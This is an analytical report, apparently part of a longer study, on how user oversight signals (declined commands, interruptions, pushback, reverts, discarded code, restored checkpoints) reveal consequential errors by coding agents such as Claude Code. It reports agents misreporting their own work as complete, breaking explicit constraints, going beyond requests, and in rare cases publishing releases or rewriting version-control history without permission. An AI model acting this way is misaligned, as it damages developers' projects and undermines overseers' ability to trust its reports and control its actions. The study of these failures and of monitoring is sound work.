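|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands | 100 | 10,000 |
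| Dangerous commands that users decline | 13.6 | 1,360 |
| Harmless commands that users decline | 29,997 | 29,700 |
| Share of declined commands that are dangerous | About 1 in 2,200 | About 4% |
| Share of approved commands that are dangerous | About 1 in 11,200 | About 0.9% |

Approval is weak evidence that a command is safe. Users approve 86.4% of dangerous commands and 97% of harmless ones, so an approval lowers the odds of danger by only about a tenth. Treating approved commands as safe is therefore almost as risky as treating unreviewed commands as safe.

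The 13.6% comes from paid testers who saw planted commands, while the 3% comes from Claude Code users in their own work. People who catch more dangerous commands probably decline more harmless ones too, so the true ratio could be higher or lower than 4.5. If the false alarm rate were 7%, in line with the March figure, a decline would not quite double the odds that a command is dangerous. If users in their own projects caught half of all dangerous commands and still declined only 3% of harmless ones, a decline would multiply those odds by about 17. Even then, if 1 prompt in 10,000 were dangerous, only about 1 decline in 600 would involve a dangerous command.

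The experiment also doesn't show whether a decline is weaker evidence of a dangerous command late in a session. If users still declined 3% of harmless commands after 50 prompts, a decline would multiply the odds that a command was dangerous by only 1.7, compared with 5.7 early on. But tired users may decline fewer commands of every kind. If they declined only about 0.9% of harmless commands, a late decline would be as informative as an early one, although users would still miss 95% of the dangerous commands. Settling this would require reporting how the testers answered harmless prompts at each stage.

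Rejected plans can't be much better warnings than rejected commands. With a false alarm rate of 39%, a rejection would raise the odds of danger by a factor of only about 2.6 (1 / 0.39), even if users rejected every dangerous plan. Approval of a plan could be more informative than approval of a command. If users rejected 80% of dangerous plans, for example, an approval would cut the odds of danger by about two thirds. A similar experiment on plans would be needed to measure how many dangerous ones users actually reject.

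A team can learn more from declined commands by analyzing the riskiest types separately. Claude Code's traces can record the broad category of a shell command, such as version control, without storing its full text, and a team that does log the text can pick out commands that delete production data. If 1 in 10 of those commands were dangerous, and the sensitivity and false alarm rate stayed the same, about a third of the declined ones would be dangerous. Users are probably more suspicious of prompts for these commands, so the team would have to measure both rates again for this group.

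The amount of review required also matters. A team of 50 developers who each answer 100 approval prompts a day would decline about 150 of the proposed commands daily. If 1 in 10,000 proposed commands were dangerous, a reviewer who examined every declined command would find a dangerous one about once every 15 working days. Over the same 15 days, the team would approve about six other dangerous commands.

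## Interruptions and corrections

A user can object to an agent's work by interrupting it mid-turn or by complaining in the next message. Claude Code writes a fixed line into the session transcript when a user interrupts, so an analyst can count interruptions with a text search. Complaints are ordinary prose, and identifying them can require reading the earlier turns. For example, "The list is still empty" might report a failed repair or answer a question the agent asked.

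Pushback also requires a later message, so the last turn of a session can't receive any. In the shop, the agent wrote the pricing defect in the last turn, and the developer left satisfied. Tang and colleagues found a median of five user messages in Claude Code sessions, so the last turn is about a fifth of a typical session. Developers are probably also most likely to keep the code from that turn.

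### How often users stop or contradict the agent

Baumann and colleagues search GitHub for public projects whose developers have chosen to publish session records from Entire, an open-source tool that saves these records next to the resulting commits. The September 2026 version of the dataset has almost 18,000 sessions from 707 projects and 589 users. About 69% of the sessions ran in Claude Code, and about 16% come from the project that develops Entire itself. The users are therefore early adopters who work in public, and a company with private code may see different rates.

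The researchers calculated oversight rates for Claude Code alone. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back in 45.7%. The two counts don't overlap, so users did one or the other in 50.2% of turns. A model sorted every message that wasn't an interruption into one of four categories:

| Category | What the user does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Supplies missing context, points out a mistake, or changes the requirements | The user says that the agent overlooked an available data field |
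| Rejection | Refuses or undoes the work without saying what to do instead | "Undo that" |
| Failure report | Says that the result doesn't work | The agent announces a fix, and the user sends a screenshot of the same fault |
| No pushback | Carries on with the work | The user asks for a login page next |

Corrections are the hardest category to use as an error indicator, because they include users changing their minds. If a developer asks for prices in euros and then decides on pounds, the change counts as a correction even though the agent made no mistake. Other corrections are matters of taste. Baumann and colleagues show a session on the dataset's website in which a user objects to a separate helper function and wants the same code written in place, though either version would presumably have worked.

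Studies define pushback differently. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users of coding agents from recorded sessions, excludes messages that add information the agent couldn't have had. Baumann and colleagues count supplying missing context as a correction. A team can compare its own pushback rate with a published one only if both use the same definition.

The labels are also uncertain. Two researchers agreed on whether a message was pushback in 94% of cases, so people find the question fairly easy. But the small model that labelled the full dataset matched their agreed answers on only 79 of 100 test messages, and it chose the right one of the four categories on 67. A larger model did somewhat better, at 83 and 74, but the researchers judged it too expensive because every label requires reading the whole conversation up to that point.

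If the model mislabels 21% of all messages, the true pushback rate could lie anywhere from about 25% to 67%. It is close to 45.7% only if the missed cases and the false ones roughly cancel out. A team can correct for this by labelling a few hundred of its own messages by hand. Suppose the hand labels show that the model catches 85% of real pushback and wrongly flags 25% of other messages, which would fit an accuracy of about 79%. Then

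true rate = (45.7% − 25%) / (85% − 25%) = 34.5%.

Pushback also varies with the type of work. When Baumann and colleagues grouped messages by topic, pushback reached 74% in two groups, user interface work and the debugging of version-control records. The second group came mostly from Entire's own project. People notice a misplaced button immediately and tend to have opinions about it, but it seldom does lasting damage. A team that moves from database work to interface work could therefore see its pushback rate rise while its consequential errors become rarer.

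### Why users interrupt

Anthropic had Claude read 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code, along with the surrounding sessions, and group them by reason. The company lists the five most common reasons. The last column of the table below is a judgement about whether each reason can point to a mistake by the agent.

| Reason for the interruption | Share | Could it mark an error? |
|---|---|---|
| To provide missing technical context or corrections | 32% | Sometimes |
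| Claude was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% | Sometimes |
| The user had enough help to proceed alone | 7% | No |
| The user wanted to take the next step, such as testing or committing | 7% | No |
| To change requirements during the task | 5% | No |
| Reasons not listed | 32% | Unknown |

The two groups that could contain errors make up 49% of interruptions. If every unlisted interruption also marked an error, the total would be 81%, so at least 19% mark no error. The data don't provide a useful minimum for the share that mark errors, because the largest group combines users who correct a mistake with users who add something they forgot to mention, and Anthropic doesn't report how many there are of each. Privacy rules also prevented its staff from reading the sessions to check Claude's sorting.

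A user who forgot to mention something may not have been careless. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), a study of agents that operate websites, participants often stated a preference only after watching the agent go against it. Someone who asked for toothpaste, for example, might name a brand only after the agent picked another. Such an interruption is weak evidence of whether the agent would do damage unsupervised.

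The second group, "slow, hanging or excessive", covers very different problems. A user might stop an agent because it keeps rereading the same file, which wastes money and patience, or because it has started rewriting a module nobody mentioned, which could break something. Only the unrequested rewrite is likely to lead to a consequential error.

Anthropic also found that people interrupt more often when the task is more complex. This could make interruptions look more predictive than they are. If hard tasks produce both more interruptions and more defects, sessions with interruptions will contain more defects even if the two are otherwise unrelated. An analyst should therefore compare interrupted and uninterrupted sessions of similar difficulty.

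The agent's last action before an interruption can help separate these cases. Baumann and colleagues found that in 14.7% of interrupted turns, the last tool call was the one Claude Code uses to finish planning and ask to start work, although that call makes up only 0.1% of all tool calls. Many of these interruptions were probably objections to the plan, so a team that already counts rejected plans may count the same event twice if it also counts interruptions.

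Other interruptions do follow clear mistakes. In one session, a user asked for a change to a README file, and the agent began running installation commands. The user stopped it and repeated the request word for word. The mistake was consequential only if the commands damaged something.

### From objections to episodes

Tang and colleagues went further than counting objections. They tried to work out what each one was about and what it cost. Their method has five steps:

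1. They collected 20,574 sessions. Of these, 14,789 came from SpecStory, a tool that saves chat histories as files in a project, and 5,785 came from an earlier release of SWE-chat.
2. They shortened long agent turns by cutting out the middle, but kept every user message in full.
3. A model, GPT-5.4, read each session as a whole and proposed episodes in which the agent had departed from what the developer asked for or meant. Each record needed a description, a confidence rating, and quotations with turn numbers. The researchers dropped records with low confidence.
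4. In a second pass, the model judged whether the quotations supported the description, and it discarded the record if they didn't. This left 16,118 of 29,896 records.
5. The model labelled each remaining episode by form, cause, damage and resolution.

The model had to read whole sessions because an objection in the eighth turn may make sense only alongside an instruction in the third. The second pass removed records without an objection, as well as many that relied on something outside the log. For instance, a record might claim that the agent never edited a file, when it could have made an edit that the chat history didn't capture.

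In the experts' check, the method's precision was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.89 to 0.96). To test how many episodes the method misses, two people read 30 sessions and rated its coverage from 0 (it missed the valid episodes) to 2 (it found them all). The average was 1.77, so the method seems to find most breakdowns that a developer complained about.

Tang and colleagues counted about 5 episodes per 100 user turns in command-line sessions, the setting where Claude Code runs, while Baumann and colleagues found pushback in 45.7% of Claude Code turns. One episode can include several objections, and Tang and colleagues instructed the model to record only problems that materially held the developer up. They also didn't count changes of mind. Much of the pushback in Baumann and colleagues' study is therefore too minor, or too little the agent's fault, to count as an episode. The two studies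 also share some sessions, so they don't confirm each other independently.

The episodes fall into seven forms. One episode can have more than one, so the shares add up to about 130%.

| Form | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking an explicit constraint | 38.33% | Asked for a minimal database change, the agent sets up a full migration |
| Misreading what the developer wants | 26.95% | Asked to split a list into pages, the agent makes it scroll endlessly |
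| Misreporting its own work | 22.58% | The agent confirms that all ten tasks are complete, and the feature fails at once |
| Faulty implementation | 17.82% | A new test expects the wrong year, so it fails |
| Misdiagnosing the project | 11.56% | The agent blames old settings for errors that are in the code |
| Going beyond the request | 10.20% | Asked why a slide is in landscape format, the agent changes the format |
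| Malformed commands | 2.87% | The agent uses syntax from a different command shell |

These forms carry different levels of risk. Of the faulty implementations, 25% damaged the project, about three times the share for all episodes. An agent's inaccurate report of its work may do no harm itself, but a developer who believes it has less reason to look for a defect.

The mix of forms also changed between February 2025 and April 2026. Episodes became less frequent per user turn, but broken constraints and misreported work each made up a larger share of the total. Tang and colleagues caution that changes in the models and in the kinds of session affect these trends. Still, a team that counts only the total could miss a shift from bugs that users notice to false claims that they may overlook.

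### How serious the episodes were

On the study's severity scale, 90.50% of episodes only took extra effort from the developer or reduced their trust, 8.44% caused damage that was easy to reverse, and 0.07% (11 episodes) caused damage that was hard to reverse.

The count of 11 is uncertain. The model couldn't determine the outcome of another 0.91% of episodes, or about 147, and if a tenth of those had ended badly, the count would more than double. The researchers also ran a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, over 500 sessions and report that its share of hard-to-reverse damage stayed below 2%. This is consistent with such damage being rare, but a 2% rate would mean 322 of the 16,118 episodes rather than 11.

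In most of the 11, an agent did something it had no permission to do. One agent published a release without waiting for confirmation. Another rewrote the version-control history and deleted the developer's uncommitted work. In nine of the 11, the damage was to the wider project or to outside systems, whereas about three quarters of the easily reversed damage was to the code the agent was working on. An objection to what an agent did to a server or to the project's history therefore deserves more attention than one about a function it just wrote.

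The 0.07% figure covers only damage that came from the behaviour the developer objected to and was visible in the session log, so it is not the predictive value of pushback for consequential errors. The episode about the rounding module in the shop's session would count as harmless, although the same session produced the defect that caused the shop to sell goods for nothing. To get the predictive value, a team would have to search sessions with pushback for every consequential error, including those the user never mentioned.

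### Whether pushback marks serious harm or prevents it

These results could mean that pushback is a poor marker of serious harm. Users object often, mostly over preferences, misunderstandings and small bugs, so treating pushback as a sign of serious harm would nearly always raise a false alarm.

A comparison of agent-written and human-written code gives this reading weak support. Baumann and colleagues found 0.47 security findings per 1,000 lines in commits where the agent wrote more than 99% of the code, against 0.12 where people wrote all of it. Users pushed back about equally often in both cases. If pushback tracked this kind of defect, it should have been more common where the agent wrote the code. The support is weak because the findings come from Semgrep, and few of them are likely to be consequential errors.

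Tang and colleagues favour the other reading, that damage is rare because users push back. They argue that developers put in the work to deal with an agent's mistakes before those mistakes spread into the project, and they warn that this protection may not last as agents work longer without supervision. They report that in 91.49% of the episodes with a visible resolution, the agent fixed the problem only after pushback.

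That last figure is weaker evidence than it seems. The study includes only episodes with an objection, so most of its resolutions were bound to follow pushback. The outcome was also visible in only 9.33% of episodes.

Better support comes from cases in which a user stepped in before the damage. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* reports that users sometimes stop an agent to prevent mistakes, especially ones they couldn't undo. In the cloud configuration episode, the developer's first objection came too late to save the users' data. A later change would have deleted the user accounts again, but an error message exposed it, and the developer told the agent to stop making changes and only plan a recovery.

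Experiments with automatic supervisors also show that intervening can change a task's outcome. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026) describes a small model that examines each action before it runs and can allow it, redirect the agent, or pause it. With this supervisor, one agent solved 44% of a set of programming tasks, up from 30% without it. However, solving more tasks doesn't necessarily mean doing less damage, and the researchers trained the supervisor on judgements made with knowledge of how earlier runs had turned out, an advantage users don't have.

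The session logs can't decide between the two readings, because both produce the same log. Consider two invented worlds with 10,000 episodes of pushback each:

| | Pushback is mostly about trifles | Pushback prevents most serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes that would have ended in serious damage without pushback | 10 | 500 |
| Damage that pushback prevented | 3 | 493 |
| Serious damage in the log | 7 | 7 |

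In both columns, 0.07% of episodes end in serious damage. But to find one instance of dangerous agent behaviour, a reviewer would have to read 1,000 episodes in the left column and only 20 in the right.

A fall in pushback would also mean different things in the two worlds. Suppose users grow tired and let half of these episodes pass, regardless of how dangerous they are. In the left column, serious damage would rise from 7 cases to 8 or 9, while in the right column it would rise to about 250. A team in the right column's world that treated less pushback as good news would miss that its main protection was failing.

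The truth may well lie between the two columns. Most pushback can concern minor issues while a small part prevents serious harm. Both would be true of the session in the shop if the rewritten rounding module had contained a bug.

### Data that would separate the two readings

An analyst doesn't know what would have happened if the user had said nothing, but timing can easily rule out some cases. An objection can't have prevented damage that was already complete, so the analyst can set aside any objection made after the harmful command had run or the faulty code had reached customers.

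For the rest, a team could save a copy of the project at the moment of each objection. Reviewers who don't see the user's message could then test the rejected code and judge what harm it would have done. Ordinary chat logs aren't enough for this, and Tang and colleagues call for snapshots of the project's state. The method works less well when the user stopped the agent before it wrote the faulty code, because reviewers would have to guess what the agent was about to do.

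Replaying the session avoids some of that guesswork. The team restores the copy in an isolated environment, removes the objection, and lets the agent continue. The environment must contain something to damage, such as a copy of the price table, or every replay will look harmless. The agent may also act differently each time, so each case needs several runs. According to Baumann and colleagues, the SWE-Together benchmark already turns sessions from their dataset into tasks that an agent can run with a simulated user, so much of the tooling exists.

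If the simulated user raises the same complaint one turn later, the original objection will look unnecessary in the replay. If it never objects to anything, the replay measures the value of all supervision instead of the value of one message. A sensible compromise is a simulated user that carries on with the task but never mentions the problem under test.

The replay can be fairly small. In the hypothetical scenario where pushback prevents most serious harm, 5% of objections stop something dangerous, so 200 replayed cases should include about ten of these. In the other scenario, they would most likely include none. Finding none would rule out the 5% share, though the true share could still be as high as about 1.5%.

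A randomised trial could test prevention in live use by varying what an automatic supervisor does, since a company can't reasonably forbid users to object when an agent is about to delete their data. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial at Meta, where a second model looks for misbehaviour such as ignored instructions, endless loops and failed tool calls. In some randomly chosen runs, the second model only recorded what it found, while in others it also sent the agent advice. It flagged misbehaviour in 18.61% of its checks without advice and 15.14% with it.

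The difference suggests that the advice changed the agent's behaviour, but the detector's success was measured with the detector itself, and no one tracked whether the code did damage. The test also treated about 8,000 checks as independent when they came from 1,470 runs, so it overstates the certainty of the result.

In a separate 15-day trial with half of the live traffic in each group, Nanda and colleagues found that engineers intervened 4.2% less often per session when the supervisor gave advice. Because the advice was assigned at random, a different mix of users is unlikely to explain the drop. This is some of the best evidence that people intervene in response to an agent's misbehaviour, but the link looks weak, because flagged misbehaviour fell by almost a fifth in the other experiment. This suggests that engineers often intervene for other reasons or ignore much of what the detector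 flags.

To measure serious harm, a company would have to follow the code from both groups after the sessions end and count consequential errors using independent sources. If 0.4% of sessions without advice led to a consequential error, and advice halved that share, the trial would need about 12,000 sessions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The trial would test whether a supervisor's advice prevents harm. Because users could still object in both groups, only the replays would test what their objections prevent.

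## Reverted commits, discarded code and restored checkpoints

Users can also reject an agent's work by undoing it, often without writing to the agent. They may delete its code before committing, restore a checkpoint, or revert the commit days later. These reactions come later than a declined command, but by then the user has usually seen more of the result. Reverts appear in version control, and restored checkpoints appear in the tool's log. To find discarded code, an analyst has to compare the session record with the commit.

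### Finding reverts in the commit history

Explicit reverts are the easiest to find because Git's command for undoing a commit writes a standard message. The message starts with "Revert", repeats the original commit's title and gives its hash, a unique identifier. An analyst can search for this pattern and use the hash to find the original commit.

*Impact of Tool Support in Patch Construction* (2018) measured how often developers explicitly reverted Linux kernel patches. They reverted 2.81% of patches written by hand, but only about 0.3% of those made with the help of bug-finding or patch-generating tools. For patches based on a tool's warning, the median delay before a revert was 250 days.

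Even explicit reverts can be hard to match to a session. Many teams combine a branch's commits into one when they merge it, and the combined commit gets a new hash. A later revert refers to that new hash, which is missing from the agent's session record, so the team needs a list that links old hashes to new ones. Someone may also revert the revert, which brings the agent's code back.

Developers often undo a change by hand and give the commit an ordinary message. To find these reverts, an analyst compares the versions of each file from before the agent's commit, just after it, and a later point. If the later version is identical to the first, someone has undone the whole change to that file. This check takes little compute because Git identifies each version of a file by a hash of its contents. For partial reverts, the analyst counts how many lines the agent added have disappeared and how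 many it removed have come back.

Missing lines don't prove a revert, because someone may have replaced them with better code. *Understanding Code Understandability Improvements in Code Reviews* (2024) followed 314 accepted patches that made code easier to read. Of these, 54 were no longer in the latest version of the file, but developers had reverted only two of them.

Suppose the agent in the invented shop makes five commits in a week, starting with the price import.

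| Agent's commit | What people did later | Message of the later commit | Found by message search? | Found by comparing files? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up the price import | A colleague reverted it | "Revert", the old title and the hash | Yes | Yes |
| Cache the supplier list | The developer put the old file back | "Clean up supplier code" | No | Yes |
| Retry failed downloads | The developer removed the retries but kept a new log message | "Fix timeouts" | No | Yes, as a partial revert |
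| Rename the price fields | The developer erased the commit from the history | None | No | Only if the analyst starts from the session's record of commits |
| Log the import time | Nothing | None | No revert to find | No revert to find |

Searching commit messages gives a revert rate of 20%. Comparing files raises it to 60%, and starting from the session's list of commits raises it to 80%. The undercount from searching messages would matter less if it stayed the same from month to month, but it depends on how the developer undoes changes. If the developer switches from restoring files by hand to using Git's revert command, the rate found by searching messages could triple while the agent's work stays the same.

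Real projects show the same gap. *On the Relationship between Refactoring Actions and Bugs* (2020) looked at bug fixes in code that developers had earlier refactored (restructured without changing what it does). In 9% of cases, the fix restored the code to how it was before the refactoring, and none of these fixes was an explicit revert. However, *An Empirical Study on the Impact of Change Granularity in Refactoring Detection* (2026) found that when developers revert a refactoring, they usually mention it in the commit message. A team can measure its own undercount by comparing file versions for a few hundred commits.

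*Was It Never Collected, or Rewritten Away?* (2026) traced 1.1 billion commits listed in a public log of GitHub activity and found that developers had later erased 6.47% of them by rewriting the project's history. Developers probably erased many of these during routine tidying before a merge, but a search of the remaining history would miss any rejected work among them.

### Code that never reaches a commit

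Users throw away much of an agent's code before version control ever records it. To measure this, an analyst needs to know who wrote each line. Baumann and colleagues work this out by replaying the session:

1. They take the files as they stood at the previous commit and mark every line as old.
2. They repeat each of the agent's file edits in order and mark the lines it adds as the agent's.
3. They record which of its own lines the agent later deletes or replaces.
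4. They compare the result with the files the user committed.

The table shows what happened to the agent's code. The last row is the remainder after the other three.

| What happened to the agent's code | All sessions | Agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code | Agent and user both wrote committed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| It reached the commit | 59.4% | 65.0% | 55.9% |
| The agent overwrote it | 8.1% | 6.2% | 9.3% |
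| The user deleted it | 29.8% | 26.7% | 31.7% |
| The user overwrote it | 2.7% | 2.1% | 3.1% |

The 8.1% that the agent overwrote also includes rejections. According to Baumann and colleagues, agents typically overwrite their own code after a user objects and asks for a different version. Counting both the objection and the overwritten lines would count the same rejection twice.

The 29.8% is not an error rate, because a user may delete a temporary test script that is no longer needed or drop one of two designs after comparing them. The researchers checked 100 deletions by hand and found that in 92 of them the code didn't reappear in the commit in any form. Users had therefore dropped most of this code, but the check doesn't show why.

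The share that survived may also be too high. Users who abandon all of the agent's work leave no session in the dataset. The breakdown also leaves out sessions in which people wrote all of the committed code, and in some of those the user may have rejected everything the agent wrote. Replaying edits may credit new lines to the user if the agent changes a file through a shell command instead of its editing tool.

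The share of agent code that reached a commit rose from 44.3% in the dataset's April release to 59.4% in its September release. Agents may have improved, but the number of projects also grew from 205 to 707, and Claude Code's share of the sessions fell from 85% to 69%. A company that sees a similar rise in its own data should first check whether the same people are still using the same tools for the same kind of work.

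Survival was higher, at 65.0%, in sessions where the agent wrote nearly all of the committed code. Baumann and colleagues note that this could mean better output or less scrutiny. For example, if 40 of every 100 lines deserved deletion in both kinds of session, users who read everything would delete all 40, leaving 60% of the code. Users who only skimmed it might delete 35, leaving 65%, including five lines that should have been deleted.

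Other evidence makes the second explanation plausible. Scans found more security weaknesses per line in code that agents wrote almost alone. Reviewers also seem to be reading less closely. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), by June 2026 human comments per 1,000 lines had fallen to 36% of the early 2024 rate on pull requests with traceable AI use, and to 46% on other pull requests. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests on GitHub received no review.

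A team could separate the two explanations by giving reviewers a sample of surviving code from both kinds of session without telling them which is which. If the code that agents wrote almost alone contained more defects, its higher survival rate would be a warning sign.

### How long code lasts after the merge

Committed code may not stay in the project, so several researchers have measured how long merged lines remain unmodified. Some found that agents' code lasts longer than human code, some that it lasts about as long, and some that people change it sooner.

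*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tested whether differences in method could explain the disagreement. It ran 88 analyses on 854,139 lines of code from 2,802 merged pull requests in 215 projects. The analyses differed in choices such as how to track moved lines, whether to count each line or each pull request once, and whether to compare agents with people across all projects or only within the same project.

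Code from agents that work under a developer's supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to last longer than human code. The choice of analysis changed the size of this difference but almost never its direction. For Devin, which works more independently, the result depended on the choice of analysis. Across projects, 15 of 22 analyses found that developers modified Devin's code sooner than human code when the analyses treated every line as independent evidence. Only 3 of 22 did when they allowed for lines in the same project changing together, about as many as with random labels. No analysis found a difference within projects.

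The independence assumption is easy to get wrong. A developer who reformats a folder may change thousands of lines in one commit, but has made only one decision. A team with a few large projects could mistake that decision for strong evidence about its agent.

A modified line may also have been correct, because people change working code to add features. Rahman and colleagues tried to identify the reason for each modification from the commit. Labels from language models matched human labels about as well as two people's labels matched each other (kappa of 0.69 to 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), while keyword rules reached only 0.38. The keyword labels were the only ones that showed developers modifying Devin's code for different reasons than human code. A team that uses code survival as an error signal should therefore have people check a sample of the automatic labels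 before relying on them.

### Revert rates after teams adopt agents

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared revert rates for pull requests on GitHub. Developers reverted 11.5% of human pull requests, 6.1% of Codex's and 14.5% of Devin's.

The human rate is about four times the 2.81% that *Impact of Tool Support in Patch Construction* found for hand-written Linux patches, a wider gap than any between agents and people in Kraishan's study. Part of the reason may be that a pull request can contain many commits, so it has more chances to include something that a person later undoes. If a pull request had four commits and each had an independent 2.81% chance of being reverted, about 11% of pull requests would contain a reverted commit. The projects also differ, and the methods of finding reverts may too. A company therefore can't use a published figure as a normal rate for judging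 its own agent.

The agents' revert rates may also reflect the work people give them. If developers use one agent for documentation and another for difficult features, the second will probably have more reverts even if both are equally reliable.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed one software company as it adopted agents. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, about 90% of new pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work, and the average developer opened about twice as many as before.

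The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly over this period. In a model by He and colleagues, the number of reverts rose by a factor of 1.4, while the number of all pull requests rose by a factor of 1.8. The researchers read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They add that many defects and incidents don't lead to reverts, so quality may still have declined.

Another reason for caution is that human review declined as the code changed. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Developers who know less of the code may take longer to notice that something needs reverting.

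Growth also lowers the share. The company's total number of pull requests roughly tripled in a little over a year, growing about 9% a month. If a revert typically comes a month after the change it undoes, it is compared with more pull requests than there were when the faulty change went in. This alone would make the share about 8% lower than if output were constant.

The total number of reverts matters too. If every revert did the same damage, 1.4 times as many reverts per developer would mean 40% more damage per developer, even though the share had fallen. Managers can use the share to judge how reliable each change is and the total to decide how to staff an on-call team.

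In the study, pull requests with the AI label were 6.7 percentage points less likely to be reverts after the company set its goal. The figure concerns who wrote the revert, so it doesn't show that people undid AI-written changes less often. A developer can create a revert without an agent by pressing a button on GitHub. To compare how often AI-written and other changes were undone, an analyst would have to trace each revert back to the pull request it undid.

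A developer may also ask an agent to fix its faulty change instead of reverting it. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) examined pull requests that repaired earlier work by agents, and found that agents wrote an average of 87.4% of the commits in the repairs they opened. As such repairs become easier, a team's revert rate could fall even if its agent makes as many mistakes as before. Counting reverts and follow-up fixes together avoids this problem, but brings back the difficulty of tracing a fix to its cause.

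### Why people undo or refuse a change

Git's default revert message identifies the reverted commit, but the developer has to add the reason. The code may be wrong, or the developer may have committed it too early, which *Impact of Tool Support in Patch Construction* describes as common. Developers also sometimes revert working code because it is incompatible with something else. In one case from *On the Relationship between Refactoring Actions and Bugs*, a developer restored an old way of handling timestamps to keep the program compatible with earlier versions.

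Studies of agents' commits tend to report how often people revert them but not why. The closest evidence on the reasons comes from pull requests that people closed without merging. Ehsani, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, selected 600 rejected pull requests from five agents and read the discussions on the 562 they could still open.

In 228 cases, no person had meaningfully engaged with the pull request before it closed. Another 142 pull requests duplicated work in a different one, and 24 proposed features the maintainers didn't want. A few were never meant to be merged, such as one titled "testing DO NOT MERGE".

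Problems with the code itself accounted for 133 of the 562 cases. Of these, 99 were failures in the automatic build or tests. The researchers classed only 19 as incorrect implementations and 15 as incomplete ones, together 6% of all cases. Treating every closed pull request as an agent error would therefore be wrong most of the time.

Some of the 228 may well have contained bad code that nobody looked at. Silence from reviewers isn't evidence that a change was sound, so the outcomes of these cases should be classified as unknown.

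*Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh, 2026) examined 306 rejected bug fixes from Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude. It found no clear reason for rejection in 49.3% of cases. Another 17.3% were rejected for inactivity, 5.9% because another solution had replaced them, and 7.5% because the agent had crashed, become unreachable or otherwise failed to do the work. Only 5.6% were rejected because the fix was incorrect. That share would rise to about 55% if every unexplained case also involved an incorrect fix.

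When maintainers close a pull request without merging it, its code can't damage their project, so a measure of consequential errors can count it only as potential harm, like a declined command. A revert is stronger evidence because the code was already in the project, but code can also be reverted for reasons other than an error.

A team can get better data than these researchers had by asking people for their reason when they revert code. A short list on the revert form, with options such as "wrong result", "bad timing" and "changed our minds", takes a few seconds to fill in. People may choose the first option out of habit, so the team should check a sample of the answers against the code.

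### What restoring a checkpoint leaves behind

Restored checkpoints are harder to count than reverts because neither version control nor Claude Code's exported events record them. The team can sometimes infer one from saved copies of the files. If a file returns exactly to an earlier state and the agent didn't make the change, the user probably restored a checkpoint or recovered the old file from version control.

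The log should also show what the user restored. A user who rewinds the conversation but keeps the files may only want to ask a question differently, whereas restoring the files discards work the agent had done.

A restore doesn't necessarily return the project to its earlier state. The table compares three ways to undo four hypothetical actions by the agent in the shop.

| What the agent did | Restoring a Claude Code checkpoint | Restoring a snapshot of all project files | Reverting the commit |
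|---|---|---|---|
| Changed the import program with its editing tool | Undoes it | Undoes it | Undoes it, if someone committed the change |
| Deleted a settings file with a shell command | Doesn't bring the file back | Brings the file back, if the snapshot included it | Brings the file back, if version control had a copy |
| Emptied the price table in the database | No effect | No effect | No effect |
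| Emailed a wrong order to a supplier | No effect | No effect | No effect |

The last two actions are the most likely to cost the shop money. A restored checkpoint could appear in the log after any of the four, and a reader might assume the problem was over.

*Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) reviews public evidence on how well such recovery works in 50 systems: 26 coding agents, 12 other programs for running agents over long periods, and 12 research prototypes. It covers eight ways of limiting or repairing damage, including undoing changes, resuming after a crash, asking for approval, and keeping logs.

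The search found 128 reports of someone using one of these methods in real work. The run recovered fully in 19 and partly in 54, recovery failed in 45, and the outcome was unclear in the other ten. Undoing the agent's changes led to full recovery in only one of 15 reports, and resuming from a saved state in only one of 27. Logs had the best results, with seven full recoveries and no outright failures in 25 reports, because they helped people work out what had happened and repair it themselves.

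Hapuarachchi stresses that these figures are not failure rates. For 98 of the 128 reports, the only evidence from users was a GitHub issue, and people rarely open issues to report successful restores. The 128 reports also include only one outcome for each combination of system and method, so a tool with thousands of successful restores counts no more than one with a single failure. Language models did the initial grading, and Hapuarachchi alone checked every label.

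The review is more useful for showing how recovery goes wrong. A user of the coding agent Aider lost their own uncommitted work when they undid a bad edit. A user of another agent, Kilo Code, found that reverting removed the main agent's edits but not those of the sub-agents it had given parts of the task to. None of the 38 coding agents and other programs in everyday use offered a way to reverse effects an agent had already caused in outside systems. A few research prototypes do, but Hapuarachchi found no reports of anyone using this feature in real work.

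Even a restore that works as designed can cause trouble. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) shows that restored files and memory may no longer match what has happened outside the agent since the checkpoint. If the shop's agent returns to a point before it emailed the supplier, for example, it might send the order again.

Nobody knows how often restores succeed in ordinary use. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found 27 that dealt with rollback, and none of them reported a success rate. A company could measure this itself by comparing the project's files with the saved state just after each restore. It would also check whether the agent had run shell commands or contacted outside systems since that state was saved. Restores with a mismatch or unreversed outside effects deserve a reviewer's attention first. A restore that returns every file and follows only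 local edits is much less likely to involve a consequential error.

### Damage that leaves no revert

The worst errors can destroy the records that an analyst would search. A September 2026 case involved about 48,000 deleted files and a destroyed Git object database, the part of a repository that holds the committed versions of every file. Git needs this database to revert a commit, so a user whose copy has lost it can't undo the damage in the normal way.

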